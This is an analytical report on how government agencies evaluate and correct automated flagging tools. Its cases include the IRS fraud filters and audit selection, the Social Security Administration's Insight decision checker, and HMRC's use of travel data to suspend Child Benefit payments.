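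De-Arteaga and colleagues then used 46,544 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Call workers decide whether a child may be at risk and a social worker should visit. The model that the county later adopted predicts only whether the child will be placed in care outside the home. The researchers compared models on two outcomes left out of the training data: whether the social worker substantiated the report, and whether the family was offered services. A model trained on call workers' decisions was much better at finding these cases than one trained on removals from home, but much worse at predicting removals. Training on the combined labels considerably improved precision on both omitted outcomes, with little or no loss on removals.

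Only calls that led to an investigation have outcomes, so this test can't show whether the method would help children whose calls the workers dismissed. The researchers also checked for racial disparities. Calls involving a Black child made up 40% of all calls, but 50% of the highest-scoring quarter with the combined labels and 49% with removals alone. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that the method neither worsened nor reduced the disparity.

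The call workers made these decisions before the county had a model, so they can't have agreed just because they were all deferring to it. Such deference is a serious worry for an agency whose reviewers already see flags. The method will pick up the reviewers' knowledge if they routinely clear four-weekly claims, but reviewers who routinely confirm the flags without checking will look just as consistent, and retraining will then entrench the error.

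### Setting some reviews aside for learning

Past decisions are less useful for kinds of fraud or error that officials haven't seen before. To learn about those, an agency has to review some cases that the tool would not have chosen.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a separate research programme, rather than the findings of ordinary audits, to train a model that helps select tax returns for ordinary audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, which examined about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line. The IRS also used the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Leaving out the ordinary audits' findings keeps the model from learning from its own selections, but it discards a lot of information.

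The researchers tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each method to select 600 returns a year, with results available only after a year's delay. Their method sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It picks a group at random, with higher-risk groups more likely to be picked, and then picks a return at random within that group. Because each return's chance of selection is known, analysts can weight the findings as they would in a random audit where some returns are more likely to be selected than others.

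| How the method chose returns | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, weighted by risk | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Each method estimates the average underpayment across all returns, and the spread is the standard deviation of that estimate between repeated runs. The researchers' method gave up little revenue and almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied so much that a single one would typically be further from the truth than one from either of the first two methods. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, is about 31% for their method, 19% for always choosing the highest predictions, and 10%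 for adding some random choices. With a different setting, their method's spread fell to 24.5%, but it found about $1 million less in tax. Henderson and colleagues argue that many public bodies can't accept an estimate without a guarantee against bias. That is a good argument for official statistics, but an agency that mainly wants to know whether its tool is getting worse might prefer a method with a smaller typical error.

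Always choosing the highest predictions also found the most tax, though the confidence intervals for the first three methods overlap. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) found that learning reviews mattered much more in one of the customs services they studied. They had import records from three African countries that had inspected nearly every shipment, so they knew which shipments were fraudulent. They simulated a model that chose 10% of shipments for inspection each week and then retrained on what the inspectors found. They scored the model by the extra duty collected, as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have brought in.

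In the country that Kim and colleagues call T, a model that always chose the most suspicious shipments for inspection ended with a score of 0.16. When a tenth of its inspections went to randomly chosen shipments, the score was 0.57. Trade there had changed over the period, and one commodity that used to come mostly from two countries came mostly from a third by 2017. A model that inspected only what already looked suspicious could not keep up with such changes. In the other two countries, the random inspections raised the score only from 0.60 to 0.62 and from 0.83 to 0.84. The researchers also tried replacing the random choices with varied shipments whose predictions were uncertain. In country T this gave 0.58 at best, hardly better than choosing at random.

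A benefits agency may learn more slowly. About 8% of shipments in country T were fraudulent, but only about 1% of unflagged claims in the running example are bad. If the agency used a tenth of its 500 reviews to check random unflagged claims, it would find one bad claim every two rounds on average. Learning a new pattern this way would take years, so the agency would also need tips from outside.

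### The IRS's filters for refund fraud

The IRS also uses software to stop people claiming refunds in someone else's name. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS had 76 identity theft filters in the 2025 filing season. When a filter selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and tries to confirm the taxpayer's identity from data it already has. If that fails, it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to verify their identity online, by phone, in person or by post.

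Legitimate returns made up 59% of those selected by the IRS's identity theft filters on average from 2018 to 2022, 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. The improvement is modest, since the yearly figure had already ranged from 47% to 63%. In 2024 the filters selected 2.4 million legitimate returns, under 1.5% of all those filed. Of the 4.4 million returns selected that year, the IRS had confirmed only 185,000 as identity theft by late December and had neither cleared nor confirmed roughly 1.8 million. The share of selected returns that were identity theft could therefore be anywhere from 4% to a little under half. Many of the unresolved returns are probably fraudulent, because thieves have good reason not to answer the IRS's letter, but some honest people never answer either.

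The IRS adjusts the filters by changing their criteria and the minimum dollar amounts that trigger them. TIGTA describes one change in detail, though the public version of its audit omits which taxpayers were affected. Some filters had excluded a group of returns in which the IRS noticed growing fraud. After the IRS changed the criteria, selections from this group rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the share of selected returns that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. Among the 185,000 additional selections, the share was higher still, at about 114,000 returns, or 62%. The other 71,000 or so may still justify the change, but TIGTA does not report how many of them the IRS confirmed as theft. The change in the filters may also not explain all of the increase, because the comparison covers two different years.

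Some reports of missed fraud come to the IRS from state tax agencies, banks and tax firms. It received 312 of these alerts in the 2025 fiscal year up to August and acted on 94, for example by changing a filter or looking into particular accounts. In June 2024, after alerts from one state agency, it added filters aimed at tax preparers. TIGTA gives no similar count of wrong flags reported by the IRS's own staff.

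Some errors can't be fixed by changing the filters. Payers have until 31 March to send the IRS certain records of pensions and gambling winnings, and many people file before then. In the 2024 filing season, the IRS lacked the matching record for 75% of returns that reported pension income on one common form. Because the filters can't check a return against a record that hasn't arrived, TIGTA recommended that the IRS ask for a law setting an earlier deadline, and the IRS agreed.

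The IRS also uses upfront checks, which resolved 955,000 selections in 2024 and 2025 without a letter to the taxpayer. Each week it also releases returns that a further analysis rates as unlikely to be identity theft, and it released almost 634,000 of these from 2023 to 2025. This spares the taxpayers a letter, but the IRS doesn't verify their identities, so it may pay refunds to some thieves.

The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) says that the IRS suspended 2.6 million returns for suspected identity theft in the 2026 season, up from the 2.1 million reported a year earlier (National Taxpayer Advocate, 2025). Filters for other kinds of fraud stopped another 896,000 returns. It takes time to establish which of these flags are right. An interim report by TIGTA (2026) put confirmed identity thefts at about 19,000 by 26 February, a month into the season.

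Once taxpayers had proved their identity, the IRS took 13 days on average to post their returns in 2023 and 2024. TIGTA did not measure how long taxpayers took to prove their identity. IRS managers say that most do it online, but the identity verification phone line received 2.4 million calls in the 2026 season and staff answered only 19% of them. The IRS had lost 27% of its workforce since before the 2025 season. Counting delays from all causes, 1.1 million taxpayers got their refunds late, after waiting about five and a half weeks on average.

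The IRS defends the burden its filters place on honest taxpayers by pointing to the harm done when a fraudulent return gets through. The real taxpayer then has to go through a separate programme for victims, where the National Taxpayer Advocate puts the average wait at about 20 months. Loosening the filters would therefore spare many honest people a few weeks' delay but leave a smaller number waiting far longer.

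## Social Security's Insight: a tool with a built-in way to report wrong flags

Staff who use Insight, the US Social Security Administration's tool for checking disability decisions, can report a wrong flag from inside the program. Most of them are lawyers or analysts who know the rules Insight applies, so they can often tell quickly whether a flag is right. Insight should therefore be among the tools most likely to improve through officials' error reports. The agency's inspector general audited Insight in 2018, when most users had had access to it for about a year or less.

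### From a lawyer's prototype to a national system

A person whose disability claim is denied can ask for a reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then a review by the agency's Appeals Council. After that, the claimant can sue in federal court. At the hearing stage, a decision writer usually drafts the decision from the judge's instructions. If the claimant appeals to the Council, an analyst examines the decision and recommends what the Council should do. The Council can let the decision stand, change it, or send it back to a judge (a "remand").

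For years the Council kept remanding cases for the same few reasons. Ray and Lubbers (2015) report in *A Government Success Story* that remands alone did not change how judges and writers worked. Ray was an appeals judge and a manager in the office that supports the Council. Some Council members thought specific feedback would do more, but they had no usable data on errors because analysts recorded their findings mostly as free text. In 2008 the office introduced an electronic form with set questions about each decision. Council members also mapped the agency's policies as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes for a claim, and the form's questions followed the tree.

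The form gave the office a record of which errors occurred and where. According to Glaze and colleagues, nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had adopted shortcuts that usually led to a valid result but occasionally didn't. This made automating some of the checking look more promising, since a program can detect a skipped step more easily than a poor judgement.

Kurt Glaze, a lawyer at the agency who was interested in computer science, pitched Insight to the office in 2015. The office had failed to get extra staff for such projects, so it had stopped asking and freed up time by making its existing staff more productive. It could hire only lawyers for these jobs, so it looked for lawyers who also knew statistics or programming. In a pilot that began in January 2017, 46 analysts used Insight on 660 decisions. All appeals staff had access by August 2017 and all decision writers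 by September 2018. The SSA Office of the Inspector General estimated that Insight had cost over $3.4 million by then.

### How Insight checks a decision

Insight looks for about 30 kinds of problem. It first extracts findings from the text of the decision. This is easier than with most legal writing because disability decisions follow a fixed sequence of five steps, and staff write them in templates that print the headings in order. Insight then retrieves data about the claimant from the agency's case system and applies hand-written rules and learned models to the combined information. Rules suit questions with definite answers, while a learned model can help where the answer depends on wording, such as whether a paragraph gives a reason for rejecting a doctor's opinion. The agency trained the models on past decisions labeled by experienced legal staff.

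The check on age rules shows how the parts work together. At the last of the five steps, the agency decides whether the claimant could do other work, using published rules based on the person's remaining abilities, age, education and work experience. The rules divide people into three age groups (under 50, 50 to 54, and 55 and over), and older people generally qualify more easily.

Suppose a draft decision denies a disability claim by citing a rule for people aged 50 to 54. The claimant was born on 10 May 1962 and says her disability began on 1 March 2016, and the decision is due on 1 June 2018. A program can extract the rule number from the draft, look up the ages it covers, and get her date of birth from the case system. She was 53 on the first of those dates in 2016 but turned 55 in May 2017, so the rule doesn't cover the last year before the decision, and the program flags the citation.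 The judge may then find that she qualifies for benefits from her 55th birthday.

The same flag could be a false positive. The program may have misread the rule number, or the case system may hold the wrong date of birth. The program could also be using the wrong end date. One of the agency's two disability programmes insures only people with enough recent work, and they must show that their disability began before the insurance ran out. If this claimant's insurance ended on 31 December 2016, her age after that date doesn't matter under that programme, and the draft cites the right age group. Insight displays the date a claimant's insurance ends and the claimant's age at the start and end of the relevant period, so a user can quickly check a flag like this.

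Even then, the draft may be wrong. When her insurance ended, the claimant was a little over four months short of 55, and under the regulations adjudicators must not apply the age groups mechanically to someone within a few months of the next one. In its guidance, the agency generally takes "a few months" to mean up to six, so a program can detect these borderline cases. But the adjudicator has to consider the whole case before deciding whether to use the older group.

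Insight leaves all such decisions to staff. According to Glaze and colleagues, it doesn't decide any part of a case or recommend a particular remedy, and its interface reminds users that a flag is only a starting point for their own analysis. There is also a legal reason for caution. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report to ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that some Social Security judges granted benefits in over 90% of their cases and others in under 10%. Earlier attempts to narrow the gap through internal oversight led to rulings that they violated the judges' independence. A flag that points out a possible mistake interferes less with a judge than a predicted outcome would.

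Insight checks the written decision against case data, while the adjudicator has the whole medical file. A decision can be consistent and cite the right rules but still rest on a misreading of the medical evidence, so the absence of flags is no reason to skip reading the file.

### How many users report wrong flags

A user who disagrees with a flag can comment in the program, write to a support mailbox, or speak to the developers during site visits and discussions. The agency also runs a message board on a commercial crowdsourcing site, where users can propose changes, add to other people's ideas and vote on them. Developers can use the votes to see which annoyances are common, but votes don't reliably identify flags that are legally wrong. A flag that misapplies a rarely used regulation may bother only a few users and so get few votes, even though they are right to object. An error that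 Insight fails to flag may get no votes, because few people will notice it.

The inspector general surveyed 633 employees with access to Insight. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it, 204 in the appeals office and 70 in the hearings office.

| Users who said that | Appeals (204) | Hearings (70) | All (274) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flags were accurate | 163 (80%) | 56 (80%) | 219 (80%) |
| The flags were useful | 155 (76%) | 48 (69%) | 203 (74%) |
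| There was a way to give feedback | 135 (66%) | 42 (60%) | 177 (65%) |
| They had given feedback on a problem | 65 (32%) | 32 (46%) | 97 (35%) |
| Insight made their work faster | 75 (37%) | 7 (10%) | 82 (30%) |
| Insight made their work slower | 15 (7%) | 16 (23%) | 31 (11%) |

The other 97 users, over a third, said there was no way to give feedback, although the agency had several. An agency could fix this cheaply by putting a report button beside each flag and showing users where it is.

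By coincidence, 97 users had also given feedback. That seems high, given that the agency called the tool's feedback rates "fairly minimal" in November 2018, but the survey counted anyone who had ever commented. A user who complained once and ignored a hundred wrong flags would count the same as one who reported them all. People who answer surveys are also probably more willing than others to send comments, so the share among all users may have been below 35%.

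Hearings staff were more likely than appeals staff to have given feedback, even though fewer of them knew of a way to do it. They may have had more reason to complain, since more of them found that Insight slowed them down than found that it sped them up. One user said most of the flags arrived after the draft was finished, so acting on one meant rewriting part of the decision. Appeals analysts review decisions that other people have written, so a flag can shorten their search for errors.

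The audit gives no count of the flags that the developers changed in response to feedback.

### What makes a flag right or wrong

In the survey's comments, 71 users wrote that the flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, and 49 wrote that they were not material to the review. A flag can correctly identify a flaw that does not affect the outcome. Developers might make such flags less prominent, whereas an inaccurate flag needs a change to the rule or model behind it. A feedback form therefore needs separate codes for "wrong" and "right but unimportant".

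The appeals office studied two of Insight's flags and found that their precision was above 86%, meaning that fewer than one flag in seven was wrong. This is far better than the fraud filters in the previous section. The finding is compatible with 55 users calling the flags inaccurate, because those users were judging the tool as a whole. Some may have answered "no" because of a few memorable mistakes, and the other 28 or so flags may have been less precise than the two in the study.

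A more serious problem is that the appeals office was checking its own interpretation of the law. Its experts had chosen the policies behind the flags, and other teams in the same office had reviewed their work. The agency's Office of Retirement and Disability Policy, which is responsible for keeping policy consistent across the agency, had not reviewed the flags. If the appeals office misunderstood a regulation, it could write the mistake into a rule and then count every resulting flag as correct. The 86% figure measures how often two flags agreed with that office's understanding of policy, which may usually have been right.

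One user reported that Insight had flagged an error in a decision's assessment of what the claimant could still do, even though the decision complied with feedback from the appeals office. If the user was right, staff were getting conflicting versions of the policy from the office and its software, and only someone with authority over the policy could say which was correct.

The agency told the auditors that it would make the meaning and limits of each flag clearer, and that this should improve "perceptions of accuracy". But 269 of the 274 users had said they understood the problems the flags described. Some may have been mistaken, but misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain most of the complaints.

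The correct answer can also depend on where the claimant lives. When a federal appeals court interprets the law differently from the agency, the agency may publish a ruling explaining how it will follow the court's decision in that region. A check that used only national policy could therefore raise a flag that is correct in one state but a false positive in another. Insight links users to the relevant rulings.

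Glaze and colleagues argue that an agency should clarify its policies before it automates compliance checks. Before Insight, staff in the appeals office researched the history of unclear provisions and made hundreds of changes to the hearings and appeals manual. The developers say this made users more likely to agree with Insight's flags. That seems right, since a program can't consistently apply a rule that experts interpret in different ways.

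Clearer rules don't necessarily lead to better decisions, though. After federal courts sent back many decisions for failing to explain their reasoning, the agency issued eight rulings in 1996 that set out what an explanation must contain. Ray and Lubbers report that the courts kept remanding cases at a high rate, but now more often because decisions didn't comply with the new rulings. The rulings defined the fault clearly enough for a reviewer, or later a program, to identify it, but writers still had to change how they wrote.

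### Whether Insight improved decisions

The appeals office also studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts had access to Insight. Analysts used the tool 55% to 60% of the time. They recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case with it and 0.7 without it. The adjudicators who received the analysts' work returned 12.6% of Insight users' cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of other cases. Users' cases also took 4.7 fewer days on average, after adjustment for some case types that take longer.

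These differences are large, but they don't show that Insight caused them, because analysts chose whether to use it. Suppose there are two equally large groups of analysts. Adjudicators return 8% of the careful group's cases and 25% of the other group's, and Insight has no effect on either. The careful analysts use it in 80% of their cases and the others in 30%. For 1,000 cases per group, the figures would be:

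| Analysts | Cases with Insight | Returned | Cases without Insight | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 800 | 64 (8%) | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| Others | 300 | 75 (25%) | 700 | 175 (25%) |
| All | 1,100 | 139 (12.6%) | 900 | 191 (21.2%) |

The agency could therefore have found almost exactly the same difference in returns even if the tool did nothing. The comparison could also understate Insight's benefit if analysts saved it for the most complicated cases. ACUS raises the same concern about voluntary use with another tool at the agency, which put similar cases next to each other in an adjudicator's queue. It warns that the reported gains may be too high if more motivated adjudicators were more likely to adopt the tool.

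The number of errors found is also hard to interpret because analysts with Insight may have found more real errors, or they may have accepted some false positives and recorded them as errors. The lower rate of returns makes the latter less likely, but it isn't an independent test. Adjudicators used Insight about a quarter of the time, and an adjudicator who saw the same flags would have been more likely to agree with an analyst who had followed them.

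The agency could have avoided most of these problems by switching Insight on for a random half of cases during the pilot and having reviewers who couldn't see the flags assess both halves. The hearings office could also have compared the five sites where it introduced Insight in September 2017 with similar offices that were still waiting. Instead it counted how often staff used the tool and which flags came up. It recorded 6,636 uses between April and August 2018, counting repeated runs on the same draft separately. The auditors could not tell from this whether Insight had improved drafts or reduced remands.

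The agency had given fewer remands as one of its reasons for bringing Insight to hearing offices. In February 2019 it told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee a reduction, because many factors determine whether the Council remands a case. That is true, and it is the reason to have a comparison group, since the other factors would affect both groups.

### Errors that Insight misses

Neither the two internal studies nor the audit measured Insight's recall. One user in the survey had found a few legal errors in a decision in which Insight flagged none. Some misses are inevitable because Insight checks for only about 30 kinds of problem. It would be useful to measure recall both as a share of the errors that Insight is meant to catch and as a share of all errors. Developers could use the first figure to see whether their checks work, while adjudicators would need the second to know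 how much could still be wrong with a draft that has no flags.

The agency was unusually well placed to measure both. Ray and Lubbers report that, since 2010, a quality team had examined random samples of 3,500 to 7,100 cases a year that claimants had not appealed. The team recorded the errors it found on the structured form. Reviewers did much of this work before Insight existed, so its flags can't have influenced them. The agency could run Insight on those old decisions and count how many of the recorded errors it flags. The agency would have to leave out any decisions used to build the tool, and have someone examine flags where the reviewers recorded no error, since the reviewers may have missed some errors.

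However, the team had mostly sampled awards, so the samples would be of little use for studying mistaken denials that nobody appealed, which are the errors that cost claimants most. Glaze and colleagues cite an estimate that a successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 in benefits over a lifetime, plus health insurance through Medicare. An agency would also need a random sample of denials to measure how often Insight misses these errors.

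At the time of the audit, the hearings office had also made Insight compulsory only for fully favourable decisions, and planned to extend the requirement to unfavourable ones after further review. There was a practical explanation, since the office was introducing a new template for favourable decisions at the same time. But the compulsory check therefore covered the decisions in which a mistake was most likely to cost the agency money and left out denials, where a mistake could leave a disabled person without an income.

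### Keeping the tool up to date

Glaze and colleagues argue that agencies wrongly treat software as a project with an end date, after which a small team keeps it running. They compare a tool like Insight to an employee who needs continual training, because policies and working practices change. In 2017, for instance, the agency changed how adjudicators must assess medical opinions, but only for claims filed on or after 27 March that year. For years afterwards, any check on that part of a decision would have had to apply different rules depending on when the claim was filed.

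The developers also warn against relying too heavily on past decisions to train models. If adjudicators applied a regulation inconsistently, that limits how accurate a model trained on their decisions can be. One option is to filter out the bad decisions, but Glaze and colleagues prefer to find out where staff disagree, improve their consistency through training and tools such as Insight, and train later models on the better decisions. This could work well, provided staff become more consistent because they understand the rule and not because they defer to the same flags.

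The inspector general found that the appeals office had stopped tracking Insight's performance after the first five months because updating the reports by hand took too much work. If a policy change had then made one of the flags unreliable, the office would have depended on users to report it. Glaze created Insight and Ray helped run the office that developed it, so both had an interest in its success, but they and their co-authors acknowledge that formal evaluation of its effects on accuracy and remands has been limited. The audit doesn't refute their case for continuous improvement, but it shows that the agency paid to build the tool without setting aside enough staff time to check whether it still worked.

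Automatic records could make up for some of the missing reports. Glaze and colleagues recommend logging what staff do in their software, which takes no effort from the user. At the time of the audit, the agency planned to count how often writers updated a decision in response to a flag. A flag that writers almost never act on deserves attention even if nobody complains about it, though developers would still have to ask some users why they ignored it. Staff may act on flags they disagree with if they think managers are watching, so Glaze and colleagues suggest promising not to use such data in performance evaluations.

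### What followed the audit

The inspector general recommended that the agency develop ways to measure whether Insight was achieving its goals, decide whether appeals analysts should have to use it, and have the policy office review the flags. The agency agreed with each recommendation in April 2019. It had already said it would carry out a policy review of the flags that fiscal year.

There are signs of progress on measuring whether Insight helps correct problems during drafting, which the hearings office was not doing when the auditors visited. Glaze and colleagues (2022) cited internal studies that associated the tool with better correction. Wyden and Crapo (2024), the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, still had questions two years later about the agency's main tools for disability decisions, including Insight. They asked how the agency judged each tool's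 success, what would make it stop using the tool, and how it had measured the effect on human decisions. They asked the same questions about every tool, so their letter is not evidence of a particular problem with Insight.

The senators also asked what extra steps reviewers must take if they disagree with a tool's output. Extra steps could discourage disagreement, as Telangana's demand for reasons and evidence may have done, and so keep developers from learning about wrong flags.

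Insight remained in use after the audit. A January 2024 copy of the Social Security Administration's AI inventory describes it as giving adjudicators at the hearings and appeals levels real-time alerts, so that they can fix a problem before the case moves on. In April 2025 the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025) also described Insight as in use at both levels, and called for independent evaluation and continual monitoring of the agency's AI tools in general. Neither source shows whether the policy office ever reviewed the flags. Insight's status in 2026 can be checked in the public inventory linked from the Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* page ("super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI).

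Insight's mistakes may now affect more than the drafts it checks. The Social Security Administration's *INSIGHT* (2020), a data-catalogue entry updated in March 2025, describes the tool as a source of structured data about hearing decisions that other systems can use, including fraud-detection models. If Insight misreads a finding, an adjudicator reading the decision can see the mistake and ignore the flag. But unless someone also corrects the extracted data, the misreading could contribute to a fraud flag on the same claimant, and the official who reviews that flag may not know what caused it.

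## Child Benefit in the UK: a staff check removed and then restored

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2025 it used airline records to find claimants who might have moved abroad, and stopped paying 23,794 of them while it investigated. About 60% turned out to be entitled to the money. Checking HMRC's own payroll records first would have cleared thousands of them before they lost a payment. Staff had done this in a pilot the year before, but HMRC then dropped the step. It learned of the consequences mainly from the people whose payments it had stopped.

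### How travel records become flags

Child Benefit is broadly for UK residents who are responsible for a child. After the first award, a family may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16, so parents who emigrate without telling anyone can keep receiving it for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them. HMRC sent claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, which compared them with its travel data and returned a list of people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

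Britain doesn't currently collect border data when people leave. The Home Office relied mainly on the passenger details that airlines must submit before a journey, which show who intended to travel. If a mother cancels a holiday at the last minute, the data may show her leaving and never coming back. The matching used only flights, so it also missed people who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. Residents of Northern Ireland often return through the Republic of Ireland and drive across the land border, where nobody records their arrival. In each case the system had a record of a departure but no return, and counted the time since as an absence. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where someone lived.

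### What the payroll check did in the pilot

For the 2024 pilot, HMRC took a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant having died. Experienced compliance staff then looked for signs that people still had a job in the UK, and removed another 527, or 12% of the matches. This took some judgement, because a payroll entry may be a pension, which people can draw from abroad, and a company director can be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. The records also don't cover the self-employed.

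HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them ineligible, so 61% of the suspensions were correct. Without the payroll check, it would have suspended 4,183 people, and 54% of the suspensions would have been correct. Staff examined about eight records for each person they spared from losing payments and having to find evidence such as a bank statement.

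Even with the check, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. HMRC still saw the result as support for suspending payments immediately, because only half of its other Child Benefit enquiries found a problem. That comparison is a good reason to open an enquiry, but weak support for stopping someone's payments before asking them anything.

### Why HMRC moved the check

HMRC had planned to staff the wider rollout with people who had done compliance work on tax credits. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operational, analytical and policy staff agreed to move the check to the end of the process, after HMRC had suspended the payment and written to the claimant.

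They also agreed on a new form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It had 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot, and HMRC had not tested it. In a third, unplanned change, the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. The longer search increased the risk of flagging a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born.

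No single senior official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of moving the check. HMRC did not tell the cross-government board that had approved the data sharing about the move. It had no obligation to report changes after the pilot, although the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major ones. The 61% success rate in the board's evidence came from the travel data and the payroll check together, so it was no longer a reliable guide once HMRC had moved the check.

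Officials gave different accounts of why the check was dropped. In *Child Benefit*, a parliamentary answer on 7 November, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) said that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" it. A week later HMRC told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it had removed the check to streamline the process, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The auditors' account of the workshop fits a deliberate choice better than an oversight. A deliberate choice needs approval from someone accountable for its effect on claimants, whereas a checklist might prevent an oversight.

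HMRC told the auditors that its staff made every decision to suspend a payment. Whether that counts as meaningful human involvement is partly a legal question, but it was plainly a poor safeguard here, because staff were deciding without the payroll evidence that had cleared one match in eight during the pilot.

### What the phone calls showed

HMRC began in August with 200 to 400 new enquiries a week and scaled up from the middle of September. The audit office compared the calls from affected claimants with the number of enquiries then active:

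| Week beginning | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10 |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 5 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19 |

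HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the call rate is more informative than the total number of calls. The rate reached 13 in the week of 29 September and stayed at about that level, but HMRC became aware of a problem only around the middle of October. It opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other. If HMRC had stopped opening enquiries after the week of 29 September, it would have suspended Child Benefit for about 14,200 fewer people.

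Hindsight makes it easy to read too much into these figures. The rate had already been 10 in August and then fallen, and HMRC had no target or normal level to compare it with. Some callers may have been ineligible, and others may have rung several times. The rise to 19 in November was partly due to the repairs, because HMRC had begun letting people prove their eligibility by phone. A record of why people called would have been more useful than a better count. If a few dozen of the 85 callers in mid-August had said that they had never left Britain or that they had a job there, HMRC could have looked into the fault when it had suspended payments to fewer than 1,000 people.

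General complaint figures showed no increase, which is unsurprising because they covered all of Child Benefit and HMRC had suspended payments to about 0.3% of the families receiving it. Someone who urgently needs a payment restored is also more likely to ring the number on the letter than to file a complaint. HMRC later cited low complaints and low compensation as signs of how claimants had fared. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, so the amount paid is a poor measure of the harm.

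Journalists and members of Parliament helped reveal the pattern. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported that HMRC had mistakenly stopped payments to parents in England as well as to hundreds in Northern Ireland, and that the system was failing to record people's return from short trips. Accounts like these indicated a cause, which the call totals could not.

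### Repairs and a slower restart

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It trained the new staff to run a simpler payroll check on the open cases, and by mid-November it had used the check to reinstate 5,327 people automatically. It also accepted confirmation by phone without documents, apologised, and gave people four more weeks to reply. The auditors credit HMRC with making these changes within two to four weeks of the first signs of problems. But since temporary staff learned the simpler check that quickly during a crisis, they could probably have learned it before the rollout.

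HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into people it eventually confirmed as eligible by mid-November, and 93% by the end of December. It backdated their payments but could not tell the auditors how long people had waited on average. At 2026 rates, a family with two children that goes eight weeks without Child Benefit is about £360 short until the backdated money arrives.

The programme restarted in March 2026. Staff now check payroll records before contacting anyone, and remove other likely false positives, such as parents whose child was born after the absence. Claimants who are contacted have a month to reply, and payments continue during that time. HMRC suspends payment only if they do not reply, and then waits another month before ending the award. It now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel.

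HMRC limited the restart to 50 new enquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. Staff also called claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters. The limit rose to 100 a week in the second half of April. A slow start would not have been enough without people looking for mistakes, because HMRC had also started slowly in August 2025 and spent six weeks at a few hundred cases a week without finding the fault.

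HMRC at first excluded everyone in Northern Ireland. Early results showed that people there who had travelled to places other than the Republic of Ireland were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK, so HMRC narrowed the exclusion to those who had travelled to the Republic.

### How many flags were wrong

The audit office compared the pilot with the 2025 rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check removed. These were the results in April 2026:

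| Outcome | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

In the rollout, HMRC suspended payments to 14,156 people whom it later cleared, 59% of the total. The National Audit Office's press release gave a lower figure of "over 8000", apparently leaving out people cleared by the payroll check, who had also lost payments.

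If HMRC had run the simpler payroll check before suspending anyone, it would have stopped payments to 18,467 people instead of 23,794, and 49% of them would have been ineligible instead of 38%. The improvement might have been greater, because HMRC had already cleared some working parents by other means when it brought the check back. But the simpler check treated doubtful cases as eligible, so it may have cleared a few people who had left the UK.

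But 8,829 eligible people would still have lost their payments for a time. Moving the check therefore explains well under half of the wrongful suspensions, and asking people before suspending their payments protects many more. Asking first costs roughly one more month of benefit for each person who has left the UK. For 9,010 families with one or two children each, that is between £1 million and £2 million, some of which HMRC could recover. HMRC estimated the rollout's savings at £60 million.

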